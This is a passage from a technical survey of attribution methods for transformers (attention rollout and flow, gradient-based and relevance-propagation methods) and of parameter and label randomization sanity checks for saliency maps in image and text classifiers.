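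On the verb task, rollout had a last-layer correlation of 0.71 with the replacement scores, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. This advantage nearly vanished in a more realistic model, DistilBERT trained on film-review sentences. Abnar and Zuidema compared the methods with gradients on 100 texts and found last-layer correlations of 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Low agreement with gradients doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful, as the dispute over attention in BiLSTMs showed, but it does mean that the good results on the small model are weak evidence about larger ones.

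Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for encoders and warn that a causal mask biases it towards early tokens. If every position in a three-token text spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can attend to, then after two layers rollout gives the tokens scores of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 at the last position. The residual connection raises the last token's score, but the first token scores higher than the second only because more positions can attend to it. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each position can attend to before using rollout on a decoder. Another difficulty is that the rows of rollout's matrix product tend to become more alike as layers are added.

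### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same adjusted matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is the largest amount that can flow from the output position down to that token without exceeding any pipe's capacity. The flow into each position in between must equal the flow out of it.

A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, three paths connect position 1 to token 2. The smaller of the two capacities on each path is 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, so the flow is 0.70. Token 1 gets 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.75, and token 3 gets 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.50. These scores add up to more than 1 because each token's flow is calculated separately, with the network's full capacity available. Rescaled to add up to 1, they happen to be almost identical to the rollout scores. With more than two layers, different paths can share a pipe, so the sum of their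 separate limits can exceed what that pipe can carry. Finding the maximum then requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

Flow tends to spread high scores over a group of tokens, while rollout distinguishes more sharply between tokens. On the verb task, their last-layer correlations with the replacement scores were almost the same, 0.70 and 0.71, but in layer 3 flow's correlation was 0.70 and rollout's only 0.51. Abnar and Zuidema think flow's looser assumption helps because treating weights as exact proportions is more precise than the approximation justifies.

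The main drawback of flow is that it takes far more computation than rollout. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema estimate that rollout takes on the order of d·n² steps and flow on the order of d²·n⁴. With 12 layers and 512 tokens, that is roughly 3 million steps for rollout and 10 trillion for flow. Doubling the length of the text multiplies rollout's steps by 4 and flow's by 16. This is probably why far fewer studies have tested flow than rollout. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) left flow out of their experiments in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* for this reason.

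In *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), Metzger, Siber and colleagues extend flow to decoders and encoder-decoder models. They rescale decoder scores so that perfectly even attention would give every token the same score. For long texts, they suggest merging neighbouring tokens or skipping layers, which saves time but makes the scores more approximate.

### Are attention flows Shapley values?

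*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) gave flow some theoretical prestige. The Shapley value comes from game theory and divides a payoff among players who earned it together. If the players join one at a time, each adds some amount to the payoff on arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders of joining. It is the only division that gives nothing to players who never add anything, gives equal shares to players who always add the same, and meets a few similar conditions. In most attribution methods that use it, the players are input features and the payoff is the model's output when only some of those features are present.

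Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define a different game, in which the players are positions in a single layer, such as the input tokens, and the payoff is the total attention flow through the players that have joined. In their proof, they calculate the flow once for the whole network and assume that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Each token then adds its own flow to the payoff no matter when it joins, so its flow is its Shapley value. They argue that attention weights and rollout scores cannot be Shapley values, and they recommend flow because they regard the Shapley conditions as axioms of faithful interpretation.

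The proof has two problems. Metzger and colleagues point out that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further along. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a middle position, but only 0.5 can leave it. The total flow is 0.5 with either token or both, so what a token adds depends on whether the other is already included. Each token's Shapley value would be 0.25, but a maximum-flow algorithm may assign the full 0.5 to one token and zero to the other.

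Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, object that a network usually has many maximum flows. In the three-token example, the total flow from position 1 to all the tokens together is 1. An algorithm can reach that total while sending anything from 0 to 0.7 through token 2, and the rollout scores are one of the valid solutions. If we calculate the flow only once, as the proof requires, the Shapley value of token 2 depends on which solution the algorithm returns. Abnar and Zuidema's original scores avoid this problem because each score is the size of a maximum flow calculated separately for that token, and that size is the same whichever solution the algorithm returns.

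Metzger and colleagues repair the claim by keeping the separate calculations and defining the payoff of a group of players as the sum of its members' flows. This makes the claim true, but trivially so, as they say themselves. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht keep the single calculation and add a penalty, called a log barrier, that grows as the flow in any pipe approaches zero or full capacity. The penalty leaves exactly one best solution, and they also define the payoff as the sum of the players' flows in that solution.

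Any list of numbers, including rollout scores, is the Shapley value of a game whose payoff is their sum. Whether a Shapley value is informative about a model therefore depends on what the payoff measures, which Sarpong and Commey describe as often the most consequential choice in such methods. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that total flow reflects the model's confidence, though not whether it is correct. The link to confidence seems doubtful for a classifier that uses only one output position, because each row of the adjusted matrices adds up to 1. The total flow from that position is therefore always 1, whether the model is 51% or 99% sure. The division of attention flow may satisfy the Shapley conditions, but that doesn't show that attention flow is a faithful account of the prediction.

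### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Rollout and flow produce the same heat map for every class because their formulas use no information about the classes. If a film review is mixed, neither method can separate the tokens that support "positive" from those that support "negative". Gradients can supply this class information. If y is the model's score for the class of interest, the gradient matrix ∇A contains the rate at which y changes as each attention weight increases.

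Plain gradient-times-attention multiplies the gradient and attention matrices entry by entry, written ∇A ⊙ A. Each product estimates how much y would fall if that one weight dropped to zero and the other weights stayed the same. It is negative if increasing the weight would lower y. Averaging the products over the heads of the last layer and taking the [CLS] row gives one score per position. Serrano and Smith used the same product to rank attention weights in networks with a single attention layer.

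The gradient also depends on the value vectors. When position i attends to position j, the gradient for that attention weight is the dot product of j's value vector and the gradient of y with respect to the head's output at position i. If j's value vector is close to zero, the score is too, even when the attention weight is large. But using only last-layer products solves just part of the problem, because the positions they score still contain mixtures of tokens.

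Chefer and colleagues combined gradients with an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output and works backwards, dividing relevance among the inputs of each layer in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they get 6 and 2. Ideally, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Transformers make this harder. Where a residual connection adds two numbers, say 1,001 and -1,000, the sum is only 1, but dividing its relevance in proportion produces enormous scores of opposite sign. Where a layer multiplies two matrices, as attention does with weights and values, the total relevance can change. Chefer and colleagues ignore negative contributions in ordinary layers and rescale the shares at these additions and multiplications so that the total is preserved. They continue the propagation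 through the whole network, which gives every attention matrix a matching matrix of relevance, R_A. For each layer they then compute

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R_A)⁺

where the plus sign means that negative entries become zero. The final scores are the [CLS] row of the product of I + Ā over all layers. This is like rollout, with Ā in place of the attention weights. The missing factor of ½ matters little in rollout itself, where leaving it out multiplies every score by the same amount.

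These propagation rules have to match the architecture, and the method handled only self-attention. A simpler version followed from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. Later authors call it GAE. It drops the relevance matrices and goes back to the attention weights. For an ordinary encoder, these are the steps:

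1. Run the model, choose a class, and compute ∇A for each attention matrix.
2. In each head, multiply A and ∇A entry by entry.
3. Replace every negative product with zero.
4. Average the results over the heads of each layer to get Ā.
5. Start with R equal to the identity matrix. Going from the first layer to the last, replace R with R + ĀR.
6. Take the [CLS] row of R as the token scores.

For models that process both text and images, GAE keeps separate versions of R for connections within each type of input and between them. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, point out that step 5 is a form of rollout, because R + ĀR equals (I + Ā)R. They criticise GAE on several grounds but also list uses well beyond the models it was designed for, such as reading micro-ultrasound scans and detecting depression from speech.

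Step 3 has the largest effect on what a heat map can show. We can illustrate this by turning the three-token example into a complete model. Suppose each token's vector is a single number, 1 for tokens 1 and 3 and -1 for token 2, and each layer adds the attention-weighted sum of these numbers to the number at each position. The output is the final number at position 1. If we hold the attention weights fixed, we can calculate each token's exact contribution to the output.

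| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution | 1.54 | -1.44 | 1.02 |
| GAE | 1.45 | 0 | 0.53 |
| GAE without step 3 | 1.45 | -1.03 | 0.52 |

Token 2 lowers the output almost as much as token 1 raises it, but GAE gives it a score of zero, the same as a token with no effect. Cui and Fan describe a variant, Gradient Rollout, that keeps the negative products, as in the last row. The order of steps 3 and 4 also matters. If two heads have products of 0.3 and -0.3, averaging first would give 0, but GAE sets the negative product to zero before averaging and gets 0.15.

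Azarkhalili and Libbrecht combine gradients with flow by using the positive part of ∇A ⊙ A, averaged over heads, as the edge capacities. This makes the scores depend on the chosen class, but it also discards negative contributions.

### Bringing in the value vectors

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to include the values without using gradients. A head's output at position i is the sum of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) over all positions j, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the vector at j after the head has applied its value and output matrices. The proposed method measures the length of each term, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, instead of the weight alone.

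These lengths help explain why changing BERT's heavy attention to [SEP] made so little difference in Clark and colleagues' experiment. On 992 Wikipedia passages, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of -0.69 between the weight on [SEP] and the length of its transformed vector. Where the weight is large, the vector tends to be short, and the two roughly cancel. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only -0.06. BERT also had shorter vectors for common words than for rare ones, a pattern that the attention weights didn't show.

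Norm-based weights better describe what a head adds to its output, but they still don't attribute the prediction to tokens. They describe one layer at a time. They also measure only each vector's length, which is never negative and has no direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other would both get high scores, as would a long vector that doesn't affect the classifier's output.

AttnLRP goes much further. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, apply relevance propagation to every part of a transformer, including the feed-forward layers, where other researchers have found that language models store factual knowledge. The method starts from the score of the chosen class or next token and works back to the input, with a different rule for each kind of operation:

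- A linear layer divides relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.
- An activation function has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes through.
- A multiplication splits relevance equally between its two factors. If an attention weight times a value has a relevance of 10, each of them gets 5.
- At the softmax, the score zᵢ that became the weight aᵢ gets zᵢ(Rᵢ − aᵢ ΣₖRₖ), where Rᵢ is the relevance of aᵢ.

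The softmax rule is the gradient multiplied by the input. It can lose some of the total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output isn't due to any input. AttnLRP again splits the relevance that passes through the softmax equally between the queries and keys, so it can credit a token for attracting attention as well as for the content it supplied. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that a modified version of gradient-times-input gives the same scores and is simpler and faster to run.

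An earlier method, from *XAI for Transformers* (2022), treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), only AttnLRP also propagates relevance through the softmax and the product of queries and keys. Researchers disagree about whether this is an improvement. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that holding attention constant gave better agreement with leave-one-out scores in BERT, particularly when applied to the middle and later layers.

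They also show that the equal split can make scores depend on how a programmer arranged a calculation. For example, 2 × 3 × 4 equals 24 in either order of multiplication, but the scores differ. If the program multiplies 2 and 3 first, the final 4 gets half of the relevance and the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one of the numbers to zero would lower the result by 24. Standard attention has a softmax between its two multiplications, so a programmer can't simply regroup them like this. You et al. confirmed the effect in a small network with the softmax removed, and suspect it may affect standard attention too.

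### What each method uses

All of these methods start from a normal run of the model, so every part of the network can affect their scores indirectly by changing the numbers in higher layers. The table shows which parts enter the score calculation itself. "Gradient" means that a part enters only through the slope of the output for this input.

| Method | Queries and keys | Values | Feed-forward layers | Classifier head | Chosen output class |
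|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | As weights | No | No | No | No |
| Attention rollout | As weights | No | No | No | No |
| Attention flow | As weights | No | No | No | No |
| Norm-based weights | As weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gradient-times-attention, last layer | As weights | Gradient | Gradient, last layer only | Gradient | Yes |
| Chefer and colleagues, with relevance propagation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
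| GAE | As weights | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient | Yes |
| LRP with constant attention | As fixed weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AttnLRP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first four methods don't use the classifier head, so replacing its trained weights with random numbers would make the predictions worthless but leave these methods' scores unchanged.

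## What did the randomization tests for image models show, and how sound are they?

Randomization tests began with networks that classify images. Heat maps for these networks are usually called saliency maps, and people tend to trust one that outlines the right object. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, can do this too. For a photograph of a bird, its output looks much like that of some attribution methods. They proposed two tests to find out which methods depend on the network at all.

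### How the tests work

For the parameter randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random numbers in two ways. In cascading randomization, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked towards the input until no trained weights were left, recomputing the attribution at each step. They also randomized one layer at a time while keeping the others trained, which helps to show which layers an attribution depends on.

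For the label randomization test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network until it reproduced more than 95% of them. The network could do this only by memorizing the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared the two networks' attributions for the same test images. They argue that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the heat maps stayed the same, the maps could not have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

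The tests on photographs used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection, and randomized it in 17 steps. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of the image. Other tests used small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

They measured the similarity between two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one of the scores and one of their absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counted for or against the class. The other two were the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and a comparison of the directions of their edges. On ImageNet photographs, all four measures were close to zero when one of the maps was random noise.

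### Which methods changed

These are the results of cascading randomization:

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Did the attribution change? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score with respect to the pixel | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over noisy copies of the image | Yes, but edges remained visible |
| GradCAM | Last convolutional layer's outputs, weighted by their gradients | Yes |
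| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | Signs changed, visible shape did not |
| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient on the way from a blank image to the real one, times the difference between the two | Signs changed, visible shape did not |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each layer on the way back | Hardly |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Hardly |

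Guided backpropagation failed most clearly on a related network, Inception v4, trained to estimate children's bone age from X-rays. It produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and a completely random one.

The two methods with mixed results are harder to judge. After several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, the bird was still recognizable in the Integrated Gradients map, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But when signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

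Label randomization gave similar results. The maps from Gradients, SmoothGrad and GradCAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0 when the network had learned only shuffled labels. Many scores changed sign in the Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps, but the digit remained clear enough that an analyst could have mistaken the maps for legitimate ones.

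Adebayo and colleagues explain the surviving outlines with a very small network that applies one 3 × 3 filter across the image, replaces negative results with zero, and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the surrounding positions with positive results. In a uniform area, either all these positions have positive results or none do, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, only some do, so the gradient differs from its surroundings. This holds for any filter weights, so even a random network produces edges. In methods that multiply by the input, the object also shows because the image itself is one of the factors.

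### Signs and black pixels

An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo's team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients on MNIST stayed near 1 as the network became random. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, objected in *A Note about* and traced this result to two choices in the analysis.

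One was to include black pixels. Integrated Gradients compares an image with a blank one, usually black, so any pixel that is already black gets a score of exactly zero from every network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. If two sets of positive scores share zeros in a fraction p of the positions and are otherwise unrelated, their expected rank correlation is

3p/(3p + (1 − p)²)

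This gives 0.86 when half the positions are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Adebayo and colleagues' later comparison with random noise could not have revealed the problem, because it used photographs and noise without shared zeros.

When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that were not black, the correlation between the two maps fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. Even 0.4 overstates the similarity, because Integrated Gradients multiplies both maps by the same pixel brightness. They found that two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same image have an average correlation of 0.42.

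The other choice was to take absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero, even with the black pixels included. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports both versions and finds the same drop, so the two teams agree on the numbers but interpret them differently. The signed scores from a trained network are very different from those of a random one, but someone looking at a heat map of absolute values may not notice any difference. Sundararajan and Taly don't claim to have shown that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy, and they tested it only on MNIST.

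Keeping the signs can't help raw attention, rollout or flow in the same way, because their scores are never negative.

### Does the task decide the result?

A faithful method could also fail because the task is too simple. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so an untrained network may respond to the digit as well, and a faithful attribution would highlight it in both cases. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, treat the task as a confounder, a common cause of two things under comparison. The task determines which images appear in the test and also what the trained network learns. They propose to average the change in the attribution over different tasks to which an image x could belong:

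Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the attribution, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The last factor is the probability that image x comes from task t. The original test is the case with only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks for which a trained network should respond differently from a random one. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two small photographs from different groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. They fine-tuned a convolutional network, ResNet-18, to about 77% accuracy on these pairs. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one.

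This is good evidence that guided backpropagation doesn't completely ignore the weights, although it comes only from example images for two methods. It is less useful to someone debugging an ordinary ImageNet classifier who gets nearly the same map from an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both pass on the new tasks. Narine Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found in 2021 that results varied with the model and task, in experiments that included text.

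Label randomization has a similar problem. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, attributions for a network trained on shuffled labels should not highlight the parts of the input that were useful for the original task. But a network that memorizes shuffled labels for MNIST digits has little to use except the digits' strokes, so a map that highlights the strokes might be faithful.

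The task can't fully explain the original results either, because plain gradients did change on the same images for which guided backpropagation hardly did.

### Noise and surviving signals

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, suspect that gradients change so much under randomization partly because they are noisy. They first compared explanation methods on three ImageNet networks using a deletion test. They blurred the 30 highest-scored regions of each image one by one and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly outperformed gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Cascading randomization gave a conflicting result, with guided backpropagation doing worse than those last three methods.

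A low similarity score between a method's maps before and after randomization can mean that the method responds to the weights or merely that its maps are noisy. A method that ignored the network and output fresh random numbers each time would do well on the test, because the expected rank correlation between its maps would be zero. Binder and colleagues prove that SSIM and squared error have the same weakness. Running the random method twice on the same network would expose it. This check wouldn't work for gradients, which are the same on every run but in deep networks vary so irregularly from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise.

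Cascading randomization also leaves much of the network's signal in place. While only the upper layers are random, the lower ones still compute what they learned in training. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful attribution should give the grass a low score both before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized the convolutional network VGG-16 above its 12th layer, LRP still gave low scores to grass and the surface of a lake, and high scores to the outline of a fish.

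Strong signals also tend to remain strong after randomization. Binder and colleagues consider two equally large groups of neurons that feed into a layer with random weights, where one group's activations are at least ten times the other's. They prove that if the strong group's weighted sum is positive, the weak group's sum has at most about a 3% chance of matching it. Residual connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34 that such a connection bypasses, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so the attribution should not have changed much.

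Their deletion test is not a neutral way to compare methods. Blurring can produce images unlike those in training, and different ways of removing a region give different results, as they acknowledge. Several of them also helped develop LRP, which did well in the test. But the arguments about noise and surviving signals don't depend on that test, and they are strong reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change.

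Later experiments support the point about surviving signals. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) randomized the layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 in both directions, starting from the output and starting from the input. Accuracy fell to chance after the first randomized layer either way, but the attributions changed much faster when randomization started at the input. Guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected in the usual output-first order, changed considerably in the reverse order. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

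### Two repairs

Hedström and colleagues also developed two new versions of the parameter randomization test (MPRT), both of which they first presented in the workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited*.

Smooth MPRT is meant to reduce the influence of noise. It makes 50 copies of the image with small random disturbances, averages their attributions separately for the trained and the randomized network, and compares the two averages. As expected, maps from gradient-based methods became more similar before and after randomization, while guided backpropagation was barely affected. The largest difference in SSIM between methods fell from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore seems to account for only a small part of the differences between methods, unless much of it survives the averaging. The averaging also changes the method under test, since averaging a plain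 gradient over noisy copies gives SmoothGrad.

Efficient MPRT avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly over many. If ξ(e) is the entropy for the trained network and ξ(ê) the entropy after full randomization, the result is

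(ξ(ê) − ξ(e))/ξ(e)

For example, an increase from 2 to 3 gives 0.5. The idea is that a random network produces less certain outputs, so a faithful attribution should become more complex. Random attribution scores give zero because they are equally complex before and after randomization. But a histogram doesn't record where the scores are in the image. If randomization moved all the high scores from a dog to the sky without changing their values, the result would also be zero, even though the attribution had changed completely.

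The new test ranked the methods quite differently, placing guided backpropagation above gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. Random scores, which Hedström and colleagues included as a control, ranked lower than in the original test but not always last. In some settings, GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP did slightly worse than random scores. No method was best across all the networks and datasets.

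Hedström and colleagues evaluated the tests by checking whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances to the image or network and changed under large ones. A perfect test would score 1. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, Efficient MPRT averaged 0.65, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and the original MPRT 0.61. One of the new versions scored highest in every combination, but often by less than the variation between runs, so the improvement is modest.

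All of these networks were convolutional, and none of the other studies of the test described here included a transformer. Transformers have residual connections in every layer, so signals should survive partial randomization in them too.

### What a pass or a fail means

If an attribution stays the same after random numbers replace every trained weight, it can't help anyone find a fault in those weights. Adebayo and colleagues limit their conclusion to uses of this kind, since an unchanged map might still reflect the network's architecture. Even this limited conclusion requires a fair comparison, which keeps the signs of attribution values where they are meaningful, leaves out positions that are zero by construction, and uses a task on which trained and untrained networks should respond differently.

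A method doesn't fail the test just because its attributions stay partly similar after randomization, particularly when some layers are still trained. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), randomizing one of four layers by itself left a correlation of 0.92 with the original attribution. In cascading randomization, from either end, no correlation was above 0.30. Someone who had tested only that layer might have rejected a method that clearly depends on the network.

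Passing the test shows only that randomization affects a method's explanations. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check for such an effect, and by that standard every method that Hedström and colleagues tested passes, including guided backpropagation. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) found that its heat maps degraded under cascading randomization, and rightly concludes only that its method is sensitive to the model's parameters. A method that ranked the image patches in exactly the wrong order would be just as sensitive, because reversing the rankings from before and after randomization leaves the correlation between them unchanged.

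## What changes when a randomization test is run on text?

A pixel is represented by one number, or three in colour, but a token enters a transformer as a vector of several hundred. A gradient-based method has to reduce these to one score per token, and how it does so can determine whether it passes a randomization test. Most texts also have far fewer tokens than an image has pixels. Finally, most text classifiers start from a pretrained model, so it isn't obvious what "random" should mean.

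### Integrated Gradients on BERT

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared an image model with a text model, BERT fine-tuned on the film-review sentences of SST-2. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline. They tested the method with and without this input multiplier.

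The test on BERT used cascading randomization, starting with the classifier, with ten random draws per layer. It compared attributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and -1 when they are exact opposites. The median similarity was close to zero both with and without the multiplier. In Inception, an image network, maps without the multiplier looked random from the third randomized layer onwards. With the multiplier, the object remained visible and SSIM was about twice as high.

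Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to how token scores are calculated. In each embedding dimension, the token's difference from the baseline is multiplied by the model's average gradient. The token's score is the sum of these products, so positive and negative products cancel. Suppose embeddings had only four dimensions and "fantastic" differed from the baseline by (2, -1, 1, -2). If the trained model's average gradient is (1, -1, 1, -1), the score is 6. With a random gradient of (1, 1, -1, 1) it is -2, and with (-1, 1, 1, -1) it is 0. A pixel in a grey picture has only one product, so nothing cancels and the picture remains visible in the scores even when the gradients are random.

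Cancellation removes only part of the input's influence on the scores. If the gradient's entries are random and independent, the typical size of the sum is proportional to the distance between the token's embedding and the baseline. A token far from the baseline will therefore tend to get a large score from any network, though the sign will vary. If tokens are ranked by absolute score, the rankings before and after randomization could still agree.

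The median can also hide sign reversals. With two classes, a random classifier may swap "positive" and "negative", which reverses the sign of every score. Five draws with a similarity of 0.8 and five with -0.8 would give a median of zero, even though the ranking by absolute score had hardly changed. There are signs of this in the results. When only the classifier was randomized, the scores for one sentence added up to -0.84 instead of 4.34, and rank correlations varied more between draws in BERT than in Inception.

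The conclusion that attributions are more sensitive to randomization in text than in images partly depends on using SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The median rank correlations were near zero in both networks, with or without the multiplier. The evidence is also thin, because the main results come from a single sentence, "it is such a fantastic movie", and the averages come from ten sentences. The ten random draws per layer vary the weights but not the text.

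Binder and colleagues' concern that noise makes gradients change under randomization seems less serious for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much an attribution could change when they slightly disturbed the input. For the variant with the multiplier, this change stayed between 0.27 and 0.34 throughout the cascade in BERT, but rose from 0.29 to as much as 0.45 in Inception.

### A larger study with the opposite result

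In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both on four datasets, using 1,000 texts from each. To compare two attributions, they listed the top quarter of tokens in each and calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. For a text of 20 tokens, each list has five. If four are the same, the similarity is 4/6, or 67%. If the two rankings are unrelated, it averages about 15%.

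They compared each trained model with a second one that had started from a different random classification head, and with a copy whose head was random and untrained. These are the averages over all 16 combinations of model and dataset, in percent:

| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and random head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
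| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

For the three gradient-based methods, a random head changed the top tokens about as much as retraining did. Only KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking many subsets of tokens, clearly distinguished the two cases.

This result may not be a failure of the gradient-based methods, because the encoder kept its trained weights and evidently still separated good reviews from bad ones. On SST-2, the four models with random heads had accuracies of 21%, 22%, 30% and 80%, while guessing would give about 50%. The first three mostly gave the opposite label, and the last was nearly as good as a trained model. A classifier that has swapped its labels uses the same words as before, so a faithful attribution that ignores sign should change little.

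The scores lacked signs because Zafar and colleagues reduced each token's gradient vector to its length, which can't be negative and allows no cancellation. This is probably the main reason Integrated Gradients changed so much in one study and so little in the other. KernelSHAP produces signed scores, which may also explain why it stood out.

### Comparing two lists of token scores

Two of the measures from the image tests, SSIM and the comparison of edge directions, need a two-dimensional image in which neighbouring pixels are related. A sentence has no edges, and "not" can matter a great deal even when the words next to it don't.

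Cosine similarity works for signed scores but is misleading for scores that are never negative, such as attention weights. Two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have an expected cosine similarity of about 0.75. Rank correlation doesn't have this problem, but it weights the order of the least important tokens as heavily as the order of the most important ones. The overlap of top tokens avoids that, but it depends on how many tokens are counted as top.

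Some researchers have used no measure. Malkiel, Ginzburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting BERT-based Text Similarity via Activation and Saliency Maps*, introduced a method that explains why BERT treats two product descriptions as similar. They concluded from two displayed examples that the method passes the randomization test. With trained weights it picked out pairs such as "denim" and "jeans", and with random weights it picked connecting words and full stops. The outputs did change, but the researchers based their conclusion on whether the outputs made sense, which is a judgement of plausibility.

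Results also depend on whether tokens or sentences are scored. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, repeated the two comparisons with scores for whole sentences. For BERT on IMDB reviews, rankings from two trained models agreed more for sentences than for tokens, while rankings from a trained model and one with a random head agreed less. In almost half of the cases, the top quarters of the sentence rankings from the trained and random-head models had no sentence in common, which is close to what chance would produce. In a ten-sentence review, for example, two randomly chosen pairs of sentences have no overlap 62% of the time.

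### Short texts give unreliable correlations

If two rankings of n tokens are unrelated, their rank correlation averages zero, but any single value can be far from zero. *On relationships between Chatterjee's and Spearman's correlation coefficients* (2023) gives the variance, which is 1/(n − 1). The standard deviation is therefore 1/√(n − 1). Applied to the average text lengths that Zafar and colleagues report, this gives:

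| Input | Items to rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-token sentence | 10 | 0.33 |
| SST-2 sentence | 19 | 0.24 |
| Financial news headline | 22 | 0.22 |
| Short biography | 61 | 0.13 |
| Image in a 14 × 14 grid of patches | 196 | 0.07 |
| IMDB review | 227 | 0.07 |

When two rankings of ten tokens are unrelated, their correlation falls between about -0.65 and 0.65 in 95% of cases. A correlation of 0.5 after randomization, which would be strong evidence of similarity for an image, is therefore very weak evidence for one short sentence.

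A tester needs many random networks as well as many texts. Averaging over 100 independent ten-token texts reduces the standard deviation of the average to 0.03, but if all the texts go through the same random network, any peculiarity of that network affects all of them. On IMDB, for example, Zafar and colleagues' RoBERTa with a random head seems to have predicted the same class for every input. KernelSHAP's overlap was 85% for that model, compared with 15% to 23% for the other three.

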